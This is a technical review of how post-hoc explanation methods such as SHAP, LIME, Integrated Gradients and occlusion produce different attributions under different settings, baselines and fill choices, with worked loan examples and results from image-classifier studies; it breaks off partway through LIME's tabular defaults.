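# Robustness of post-hoc explanation methods to parameter choices and to deliberate manipulation

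## What post-hoc explanation methods compute and which settings they leave open

A post-hoc explanation method is an algorithm that takes a trained model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's output, without changing the model. Many of these methods return an *attribution*, a list of scores meant to measure how much each input feature contributed to the output. Others return a *counterfactual explanation*, a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. People use these methods when a model, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, is too complicated to read directly. Nearly all the methods have *settings*, values that the user must choose, and two sensible choices can produce different explanations of the same decision.

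An invented loan applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €10,000 and has spent two years in the current job. The bank's model computes a score of 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in the job, with money in thousands of euros. The applicant scores 60 − 30 + 10 = 40, and the bank lends only at 60 or above. An analyst runs SHAP, a common attribution method that compares the applicant with a set of other people, the *reference data*. With all past applicants as reference data, the attribution is −15 for debt, −8 for income and −5 for time in the job, so the bank would name debt as the main reason in its rejection letter. With only the approved applicants as reference data, an equally correct calculation gives −30 for income, −12 for debt and −10 for time in the job, so the bank would name income instead.

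Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a context cooperative when the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. In an adversarial context their interests conflict, as when a loan applicant wants to challenge a bank's refusal.

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) write an attribution as a function $A(f, x, \mathcal{H})$ of the model $f$, the input $x$ and the settings $\mathcal{H}$. Two explanations can differ because any of these four parts changed. The loan analyst changed $\mathcal{H}$. The input $x$ changes if the applicant gets a small raise, the model $f$ changes if the bank retrains it, and the analyst can also replace the method $A$. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta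 and colleagues (2023) sort the research by whether the input, the model or the settings vary, and found the work on settings the least developed. They also warn that researchers have used "robustness", "sensitivity" and "stability" for overlapping ideas, so it helps to check what a given study varied.

### Gradients and averages of gradients

The simplest attribution for a neural network is the gradient of its output:

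$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is how fast the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it with a Taylor expansion. Close to a given image, even a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. To draw a heatmap, they took the gradient's largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels.

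Bansal and colleagues count the gradient among the methods that have no settings in principle. The formula has none, but displaying the gradient as an image requires choices. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, while the gradient's sign carries information for white digits on a black background. They also had to cap extreme values, because a few very bright pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

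The gradient has a more basic weakness, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Gradients of image classifiers are also noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

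$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little visible change beyond 50 copies. The two settings do quite different jobs. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show, the average converges, as $n$ grows, to the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, and $\sigma$ fixes how strong the blur is. More copies bring the estimate closer to its target; a different $\sigma$ moves the target. (The identity fails if the user takes absolute values before averaging.)

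Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with the flat-function problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a *baseline* $x'$, a single input such as a black image, to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(q(t)\bigr)\, dt, \qquad q(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $q(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $\partial_i f$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with a sum over $m$ steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check the scores' total against $f(x) - f(x')$ and add steps if it is off.

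That check detects when too few steps were used, but not when the baseline was badly chosen, because completeness holds for every baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no signal and gives a near-zero model output. They prefer black for images, but acknowledge that an image of pure noise also has no signal. With a black baseline, every black pixel in the input gets an attribution of zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. *IG2* (2024), a later paper on the same family of methods, reports no consensus on which baseline is best.

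The choice of baseline can change each feature's attribution. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both attributions are correct for the comparison the user chose. The path from baseline to input is another setting. A curved path keeps the same total but divides it differently between the features.

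### Methods that alter the input and rerun the model

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. For a patch $p$ the score is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

The user chooses the size of the image patch and what to cover it with. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tries patches from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and settles on 35 × 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one, a choice based on how the map looks. A photograph with a grey square in it is an *off-data query*, an artificial input that is unlike the real data and on which an explanation method evaluates the model. The model's output may partly reflect how unusual the square is.

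LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many such queries and fits a simple model to the results. It first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, or patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, in an image. It then switches random subsets of the parts off, for instance by greying out superpixels, runs the model on each altered copy $z$, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the weighted results, where $z'$ records which parts are still on:

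$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. The term $\Omega$ limits $g$ to $K$ parts, so that the list stays short enough to read.

Here $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*, which sets what counts as near. A narrow kernel yields a linear fit to the model's behaviour close to the input, while a wide one yields a fit to a broader trend that may not hold at the input. A narrow kernel can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that LIME's samples may all fall in a flat region of the function, in which case LIME gives the same misleading zeros as the gradient. The number of samples $N$ only affects how precisely LIME estimates the fit for the chosen width.

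SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $d$ be the number of features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ now stands for the set of all features. In words: reveal the features one by one in random order, note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all the orders. The exact sum needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features, so most implementations sample. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, does it with a weighted linear regression much like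 LIME's. Its weights follow from a theorem, which removes the kernel width from the user's hands.

The meaning of "known" still has to be settled. A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from the reference data and averages the outputs. For a linear model with weights $w_j$ and features treated as independent, Lundberg and Lee give the closed form $\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. This formula explains the two loan letters. Suppose all past applicants average €34,000 of income, €5,000 of debt and three years in the job. Debt then gets −3 × (10 − 5) = −15. If approved applicants average €45,000, €6,000 and four years, using them as the reference gives income 2 × (30 − 45) = −30. Across all three features, the attributions total −28 for the first group and −52 for the second, exactly the gaps between the applicant's score of 40 and the groups'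 average scores of 68 and 92. Both totals are correct, so again they don't help in choosing between the reference groups.

The user must also decide whether the filled-in values should depend on the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features, then approximate it by drawing the missing features independently of them. The two versions agree only if the features are independent, and Sarpong and Commey describe an ongoing dispute over which to use. Defenders of independent draws say that the conditional version mixes association with causation. Critics in risk management reply that independent draws evaluate the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a long career.

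Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three desirable properties, one of which is that the scores sum to the output. The proof assumes a given $v$, which includes the reference data, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right, although it is sometimes read that way.

Methods can still disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it limits the output along the whole path from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

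### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), look for the nearest input $x'$ that would receive a chosen output $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term pulls the model's output towards $y'$, and $d$ keeps $x'$ close to the original. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. They suggest that users start with a $d$ that sums the absolute changes, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (a person's typical distance from the median), and then refine it. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much, and summing absolute values favours answers that alter only a few features.

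The loan applicant is 20 points short and could close the gap with €10,000 more income, about €6,700 less debt or four more years in the job. Suppose the median absolute deviations are €10,000, €4,000 and two years. Dividing each change by its deviation gives distances of 1, 1.67 and 2, so the search returns "earn €10,000 more". Without this weighting, and with money counted in thousands of euros, the distances are 10, 6.7 and 4, so the search returns "stay in your job for four more years". Both statements are true of the model, but the applicant would have to do very different things to follow them.

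The starting point also matters when the model is complicated, because the search can end in different local minima. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* treats this as partly useful and suggests running the search from several random starts, then either keeping the best result or reporting the whole varied set.

### Accuracy settings and question settings

Some settings, such as the number of samples or steps, control only approximation error. When everything else is fixed, the attribution has a definite value, and increasing these settings brings the computed result closer to it. When Shapley values are estimated from random orderings, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings, so using four times as many halves the typical error. A user can check such a setting by increasing it and seeing whether the scores settle.

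More computation does not remove the differences caused by the choice of baseline, reference data or neighbourhood. For example, an attribution computed against approved applicants will not converge to one computed against all applicants, because one explains why a person scored lower than the people who got loans and the other explains why they scored lower than applicants in general. Analysts therefore need to give a reason for the setting they choose.

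| Method | Setting | What it means | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Signed or absolute values | Whether direction counts or only size | Question |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level | How strongly to blur the model | Question |
| SmoothGrad | Number of noisy copies | Precision of the average | Accuracy |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline and path | Compared with what, and by which route | Question |
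| Integrated Gradients | Number of steps | Precision of the integral | Accuracy |
| Occlusion | Patch size and filling | What "removing" a region amounts to | Question |
| LIME | Kernel width and distance | How far the neighbourhood reaches | Question |
| LIME | Parts, filling and list length $K$ | What can appear in the explanation | Question |
| LIME | Number of samples | Precision of the linear fit | Accuracy |
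| SHAP | Reference data | Compared with whom | Question |
| SHAP | Independent or conditional filling | What an unknown feature could have been | Question |
| SHAP | Number of sampled subsets or orderings | Precision of the average | Accuracy |
| Counterfactual search | Distance and target output | Which changes count as small, and what they must achieve | Question |
| Counterfactual search | Starting points | Which local minimum the search finds | Both |

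The last row is hard to classify. More restarts improve the odds of finding the nearest counterfactual, so they are partly an accuracy setting. But if the search stops at a more distant minimum that reaches the target, the result is still true of the model, whereas a LIME score from too few samples is just imprecise.

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws. For the attribution methods, it is one of the settings that affect accuracy. It does not change what the method estimates, and its influence should fade as the number of samples grows.

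### Measuring the difference between two explanations

Researchers compare attributions $a$ and $b$ with several measures, which can give conflicting results. The Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$, depends on the size of the scores. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) reports it alongside measures that use only the leading features or their signs.

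Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two explanations rank the features and ignores the sizes of the attributions. If there are $d$ features with no ties, and $r_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two explanations, the correlation is $1 - 6\sum_i r_i^2 / (d(d^2-1))$. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues apply it to whichever features the user cares about.

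*Top-k overlap* is the share of the $k$ most important features that two attributions have in common. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) calls this feature agreement and also includes stricter versions that count a shared feature only if it has the same sign or the same rank in both attributions.

Suppose one attribution gives income, debt and time in the job the scores (0.40, 0.38, 0.10) and another gives them (0.38, 0.40, 0.10). The Euclidean distance between them is 0.028, about 5 per cent of the length of either list of scores, so many people would call the two the same. But the top feature has changed from income to debt. The top-1 overlap is 0, the top-2 overlap is 1, and the rank correlation is 0.5. Doubling every score in the first attribution gives a distance of 0.56 from the original, twenty times as much, but leaves the order unchanged. Someone who must state a single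 main reason for a refusal can ignore the doubling but should care about the swap, because it changes which reason they would give.

Top-k overlap needs careful interpretation because some overlap is expected even between unrelated rankings. With three features, any two top-2 lists share at least one entry, and two random lists share two thirds of their entries on average.

For heatmaps, researchers often add the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge image quality. It compares corresponding small windows $u$ and $w$ of two images by their means $\mu$, variances $s^2$ and covariance $s_{uw}$:

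$$\text{SSIM}(u, w) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_w + c_1)(2s_{uw} + c_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_w^2 + c_1)(s_u^2 + s_w^2 + c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by values near zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images. Bansal and colleagues use this average together with Spearman correlation and a comparison of edge directions to cover several kinds of similarity.

When a method involves random draws, its scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary between runs. Rerunning LIME with a new seed changes the scores even if every other setting stays the same. The size of that change is the *noise floor*, and a new kernel width has a visible effect only if it changes the explanation by more than that.

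## Heatmaps under different settings

Bansal and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how much settings matter, using image classifiers. They sampled 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, choosing only ones that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. Two were the ordinary networks GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two had the same designs but had undergone adversarial training, which exposes a network to small, deliberately harmful pixel changes until it learns to ignore them.

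The study covered seven methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area of blur that stops the classifier from recognizing an object. The researchers made a reference heatmap, changed only one setting, and measured how similar the new heatmap was to the reference. The table gives the average SSIM, which is 1 for identical images.

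| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 copies against 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion: patch size changed by one pixel | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion: patch size from 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
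| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The LIME row gives a baseline for random variation, since only the seed changed between runs. For the ordinary networks the similarity was below 0.6, so a user who ran LIME twice on the same photograph could get two quite different heatmaps. The same heatmaps looked much more alike when compared by edge direction, so LIME would seem stable on that measure alone. Bansal and colleagues think this is because every run used the same superpixels, which put edges in the same places whatever the scores were.

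Adversarial training made the heatmaps steadier for SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation. It did not reliably help when the patch size changed a lot, and for ResNet-50 the heatmaps were less similar. This may be because the training makes a network ignore small pixel changes but doesn't prepare it for a missing patch.

### Accuracy scores and averages

A different heatmap may be just as accurate as the first, so Bansal and colleagues also scored every heatmap in three ways. Localisation error measures how badly a heatmap locates the main object in the photograph. The deletion score tracks the class probability while pixels go to zero, most important first. The insertion score tracks it while the same pixels appear, in the same order, on an empty image. (Deletion and insertion both need a filler value, so the scores contain a baseline choice of their own.)

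Changing the occlusion patch from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 barely altered the heatmaps, but the localisation error for the two ordinary networks varied with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.12, about a quarter of the average errors of 0.35 and 0.46. (The paper's text gives the variation as 10 per cent of the average, which doesn't match its own table.) One likely reason the error varied this much is that locating an object means turning the heatmap into a region with a definite edge, and a small shift in the scores can move that edge a long way.

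Across four settings and all three scores, the accuracy of explanations varied 2.4 times less for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones. But the adversarially trained networks labelled only 51 and 56 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, against 69 and 76 per cent for the ordinary ones. Someone who has to explain a model already in use also usually can't replace it with one whose explanations are more stable.

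Researchers commonly report one accuracy figure for a method, averaged over a whole dataset, and such averages hide most of this variation. For ResNet-50, a new LIME seed moved the insertion score of a single photograph by about 0.04 (again a standard deviation). If the movements on different photographs are independent, the average over all 1,735 moves by only

$$\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{1735}} \approx 0.001$$

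The new seed improves the explanations for some photographs and worsens them for others, so the changes cancel out on average. That does not help a person who receives one explanation of one decision.

Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of superpixels in LIME varied the insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. They computed this ratio from dataset averages, in which the seed's effects on individual photographs mostly cancel out. Changing the number of superpixels apparently shifts the scores of many photographs in the same direction, so its effect remains after averaging. The ratio is good evidence that the number of superpixels has a large systematic effect, but the seed may still matter for an individual photograph. For Meaningful Perturbation, the same calculation gave 16.6 times as much variation for the blur radius as for the seed, and 74 times as much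 for the number of search steps.

### Patch size, noise and stopping time

To see why patch size matters, Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black background of 224 × 224 pixels and ran occlusion with patches of five sizes, from 5 × 5 to 53 × 53. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the heatmaps for the three smallest patches, up to 29 × 29, were blank. These patches hid so little of the ball that the classifier still recognised it, and its output changed little wherever the patch was placed. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, a large patch could hide all of it even when centred well outside it, so the highlighted area was larger than the ball.

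A good patch size therefore depends on the size of the object, which the user generally doesn't know before explaining the image. If a photograph contains both a large object and a small one, no single patch size may suit both.

Using more noisy copies in SmoothGrad should only make the average more precise, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps from 50 or more copies can look stable. But the similarity of 0.64 for GoogLeNet shows that 50 copies were too few to give reliable values for individual pixels.

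Changing the noise level changes the quantity being estimated. Bansal and colleagues compared heatmaps at a noise level of 0.2 with those at 0.1 and 0.3. In one of their examples, more noise made the heatmap of the ordinary ResNet-50 messier and that of the adversarially trained version smoother. The difference an analyst finds between the two networks could therefore grow or shrink with the noise level.

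Smoothing can also hide differences between models. As the number of copies rose from 0 (the plain gradient) to 800, the SmoothGrad heatmap of the ordinary ResNet-50 grew more similar to the plain gradient of the adversarially trained one, with SSIM up to 1.4 times as high on average. The cleaner heatmap is easier to read, but it would have made the ordinary network look like one that withstands small pixel changes.

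Meaningful Perturbation depends on when the user stops the search. The method learns a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and mixes the photograph $x$ with a blurred copy $z$:

$$\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + f\bigl(x \odot (1-m) + z \odot m\bigr)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term keeps the blurred area small, and the second lowers the probability of the class. The full version also rewards smooth masks. The optimizer updates the mask 300 times by default, and the final mask is the heatmap.

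The mask settled within about 10 steps for the adversarially trained networks but often never settled for the ordinary ones. On a photograph of a studio couch, the mask for ResNet-50 looked stable at step 209, noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449. The default of 300 steps falls in the noisy range, and the method provides no way to tell that 379 would have been a better place to stop.

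The starting mask is another choice. The method originally started from a circular blur, which suits ImageNet because most of its photographs centre on one object. Bansal and colleagues point out that this biases the search towards a certain kind of explanation. Random starts remove the bias but make the result depend on the seed. For the ordinary networks, heatmaps from different seeds have an SSIM of about 0.73.

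### Which choices affect quality most

Papers that compare occlusion, LIME and SHAP usually test each method as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether LIME beat SHAP because of its formula or because of how it divided the image. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied these parts independently. They combined two ways of dividing the image, four ways of choosing which segments to hide, several sample sizes and five formulas for the scores. They tested the more than 300 resulting combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, which took close to a billion model runs.

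They measured the quality of an explanation by gradually covering each photograph twice, starting once with the least important pixels and once with the most important. If the explanation is good, the class probability stays high in the first case and falls sharply in the second, so the score is the difference between the two average probabilities, in per cent.

The formula made little difference, although it gets most of the attention in the literature. With 400 random samples, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and two other methods scored between 22.3 and 24.1. The choice of samples mattered more. SHAP's formula scored 22.3 with random samples but 17.3 with a scheme modelled on Kernel SHAP's default, which starts with copies of the image that hide almost nothing or almost everything. How the image was divided into segments also mattered. Replacing square segments with superpixels and spreading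 each segment's score smoothly over nearby pixels raised LIME's average from 14.9 to 18.2 and SHAP's from 14.5 to 18.3.

The formula makes little difference only when there are enough samples. With 50 random samples, the formulas that average the model's outputs scored 16.0, while LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8. LIME and SHAP both fit a linear model, which has 50 unknowns when there are 49 segments (one weight per segment and a constant). Fifty samples are barely enough to determine them, so the linear model probably overfits the sample.

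These results measure quality, and two heatmaps can get the same score while highlighting different places. Pihlgren and Främling also caution that nobody knows how well such scores match a heatmap's usefulness to people. They filled hidden segments with the same average colour throughout, so their results don't show what happens when the fill changes.

### What to put in place of a hidden region

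Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied the filling, along with the size and shape of the patches, for a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. Water usually looks dark to radar. They hid squares of 8, 32 or 128 pixels a side, or superpixels of similar size, and filled them in five ways:

- the lowest value in the image channel
- the average value of the background, meaning everything that isn't water
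- a random value typical of the surrounding pixels
- a patch from another image
- the original pixels in shuffled order

A patch's score was the average fall in the predicted probability of water across the rest of the area the network had marked as water. A positive score means that the patch supported the prediction, and a negative score means that it weakened it.

Larger patches got larger scores simply because hiding more of the image changes the output more. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its single score can't show whether the water or the banks mattered. Superpixels that followed the riverbank reduced this problem.

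How the patches were filled could reverse the explanation. The researchers sorted the images into five groups, one of which contained mainly wide rivers and other large stretches of water. When they filled patches with the background average, water in these images got positive scores and the background got negative ones. When they shuffled the pixels instead, the signs switched. For the same images and network, an analyst could report from the first heatmap that the network relies on the water and from the second that the water distracts it.

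The fill method explains both heatmaps. Filling with the background average makes water look like land, which removes the evidence for water. Shuffling keeps the dark pixels and only rearranges them. This changes little in open water, where it even helps the prediction slightly, but at a shoreline it destroys the boundary that the network uses to separate water from land.

The lowest-value filling gave the most consistent pattern, with high scores for the background in all five groups. This consistency was a poor guide because the lowest value resembles water, so a patch placed on land looks like a small lake and the network reacts to it regardless of what was underneath. Schlegel and Hänsch tested this by removing the supposedly most important regions first and measuring how well the predicted flood still matched the true one. In two groups with little water, the match collapsed only after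 they had removed around 85 to 95 per cent of the ranked regions, including most of the background that had seemed important.

No filling was best in every group. In the wide-river group, the heatmap from the background average passed the removal test and the one from shuffling did poorly. In the group with mainly narrow rivers, the results were reversed, although the researchers suspect that shuffling did well there for the wrong reason, because it breaks up thin strips of water. The study used one network, scored only 44 test images, and compared the heatmaps largely by eye. It provides better evidence that reversals happen, and of why they happen, than of how often they happen elsewhere.

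### The baseline in Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients doesn't cover patches of the image, but its baseline plays much the same role as the filling in methods that do. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, however the model uses it, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. For this method, Bansal and colleagues varied only the number of runs they averaged, each with its own baseline, so their results don't compare different kinds of baseline.

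An image of two pixels is enough to show the effect. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, and let the model measure contrast, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$. The first pixel is black and the second white, so the output is 1. The gradient is −1 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, everywhere along the path. With a black baseline the scores are

$$\phi_1 = (0 - 0)\times(-1) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = (1 - 0)\times 1 = 1$$

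and with a white baseline they are

$$\phi_1 = (0 - 1)\times(-1) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = (1 - 1)\times 1 = 0$$

The black and white baselines each give all the credit to the pixel of the opposite colour. Both pass the checks that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, since the model outputs zero for an all-black image and for an all-white one, and each set of scores adds up to 1, as completeness requires. A mid-grey baseline also passes and gives each pixel ½. If the model were $x_2 - 100x_1$, so that the first pixel mattered a hundred times more, the black baseline would still give that pixel a score of zero.

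*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the same thing in a real photograph, where a black baseline leaves the black parts of a killer whale unhighlighted. It also describes a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, a blood sugar level of 0 would get a score of 0, although it would be fatal. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) likewise rejects the black baseline for skin cancer images, because it would give almost no importance to the lesion even though dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma.

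The method is right to give a missing feature a score of zero. This becomes a problem when the value used to represent "missing" carries information, as black does in a picture of a mole.

Sturmfels and colleagues go through several replacements, and each brings a problem of its own:

| Baseline | Problem |
|---|---|
| The valid image furthest from the input | Contains a lot of information about the input, so it doesn't represent absence |
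| A blurred copy of the input | Favours fine detail, since pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the input by chance and get low scores |

Averaging over many baselines removes the arbitrary effects of using a single random one. Expected gradients, the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws the baselines from a dataset, which the paper presents as a way to avoid forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant. For a linear model, however, the average score is the weight times $(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$, so a pixel that equals the dataset's average still gets zero. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for SHAP with independent features. The user also still has to decide which data to average over. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether choosing a distribution of baselines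 merely postpones the problem of choosing a baseline, and to a large extent it does.

Sarpong and Commey note that a straight path from an all-zero baseline can also pass early on through images unlike anything in the training data. The gradients there reflect how the model happens to extrapolate.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how the choice of baseline affects explanation quality, using 500 ImageNet photographs and a small ResNet. Plain Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image (higher is better). The ranking of methods also depended on the baseline. Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that steers its path away from steep gradients, scored higher than the plain version with the all-zero baseline (0.254 against 0.156) but lower with the blurred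 one (0.288 against 0.304).

Researchers still use black baselines despite the criticism. In November 2026, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) used one for all the path-based methods in its main comparison, "following standard practice". *FRInGe* (2026), another proposal for improving integrated gradients, warns that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail". *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that any image can serve as the baseline, depending on what the user needs, and that an all-zero image is the most natural one. It also drops the requirement that the model's output for the baseline be near zero. This position is coherent, but it means that every score describes the difference between two particular images, so a heatmap shown without its baseline leaves out half of the comparison.

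### Token attribution in language models

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated Gradients therefore needs a baseline embedding, and there is no obvious equivalent of a black image. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidates for the RoBERTa model: all zeros, the token that marks a hidden word, the token that pads short texts, and the average of all embeddings.

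Whether a model has a good stand-in for missing information depends on how it was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the hidden-word token for a model trained to fill in hidden words, so the token does represent missing information. Autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, have no such token, and using an all-zero embedding or a padding token instead gives them input unlike their training data.

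Few studies have tested how much token attributions change with the explanation method's settings, and recent work mostly varies something else. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, write that Integrated Gradients depends heavily on its baseline and path, but their stability tests rephrase the text and change how the model generates it. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) changed the input by adding a token to the end of ten prompts, then compared the important tokens before and after. The overlap was 0.62 for a version of GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 2.1, all of which are now old models.

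*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) mainly compares methods, on six open models with up to 4 billion parameters, but it also varies one setting of its own method, the number of directions in which it measures changes to the model's predictions. Raising this number from 1 to 256 improved the quality score only marginally. None of these studies changes one explanation setting at a time across several methods and reports how much the attributions change, as Bansal and colleagues did for images.

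Language models also have a source of noise that image classifiers lack, because the same prompt can produce different answers. In Shapley values, $v(S)$, the output when the model sees only part of the prompt, may therefore change from one run to the next. *llmSHAP* (2025) describes two ways to handle this. The user can store the first answer for each partial prompt and reuse it, which saves computation and preserves the Shapley properties but makes the scores depend on which answers came up first. Alternatively, the user can run each partial prompt many times and average the results, which gives steadier scores but multiplies the computation.

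## Neighbourhood width and sampling in LIME

LIME explains a photograph by switching superpixels on and off. To explain a row of tabular data, such as a loan applicant's income and age, it generates new rows, which involves more settings. The table lists these steps and the defaults in the original Python library.

| Step | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each continuous feature into bins | Number of bins | Four, at the quartiles of the training data |
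| Draw artificial rows | Sampling distribution | For each feature separately, a random bin and then a random value inside it |
| | Number of rows | 5,000 |
| Weight each row by its closeness to the explained row | Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of features) |
| Fit a linear model to the outputs | Regularisation | Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients |
| Read off the coefficients | Length of the list | 10 features |

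Before the fit, LIME recodes each feature in every artificial row as 1 if its value falls in the same bin as the explained applicant's and 0 otherwise. The coefficient for income therefore measures how the output differs between the applicant's quarter of the income range and the other three quarters, not how the output changes as income rises.

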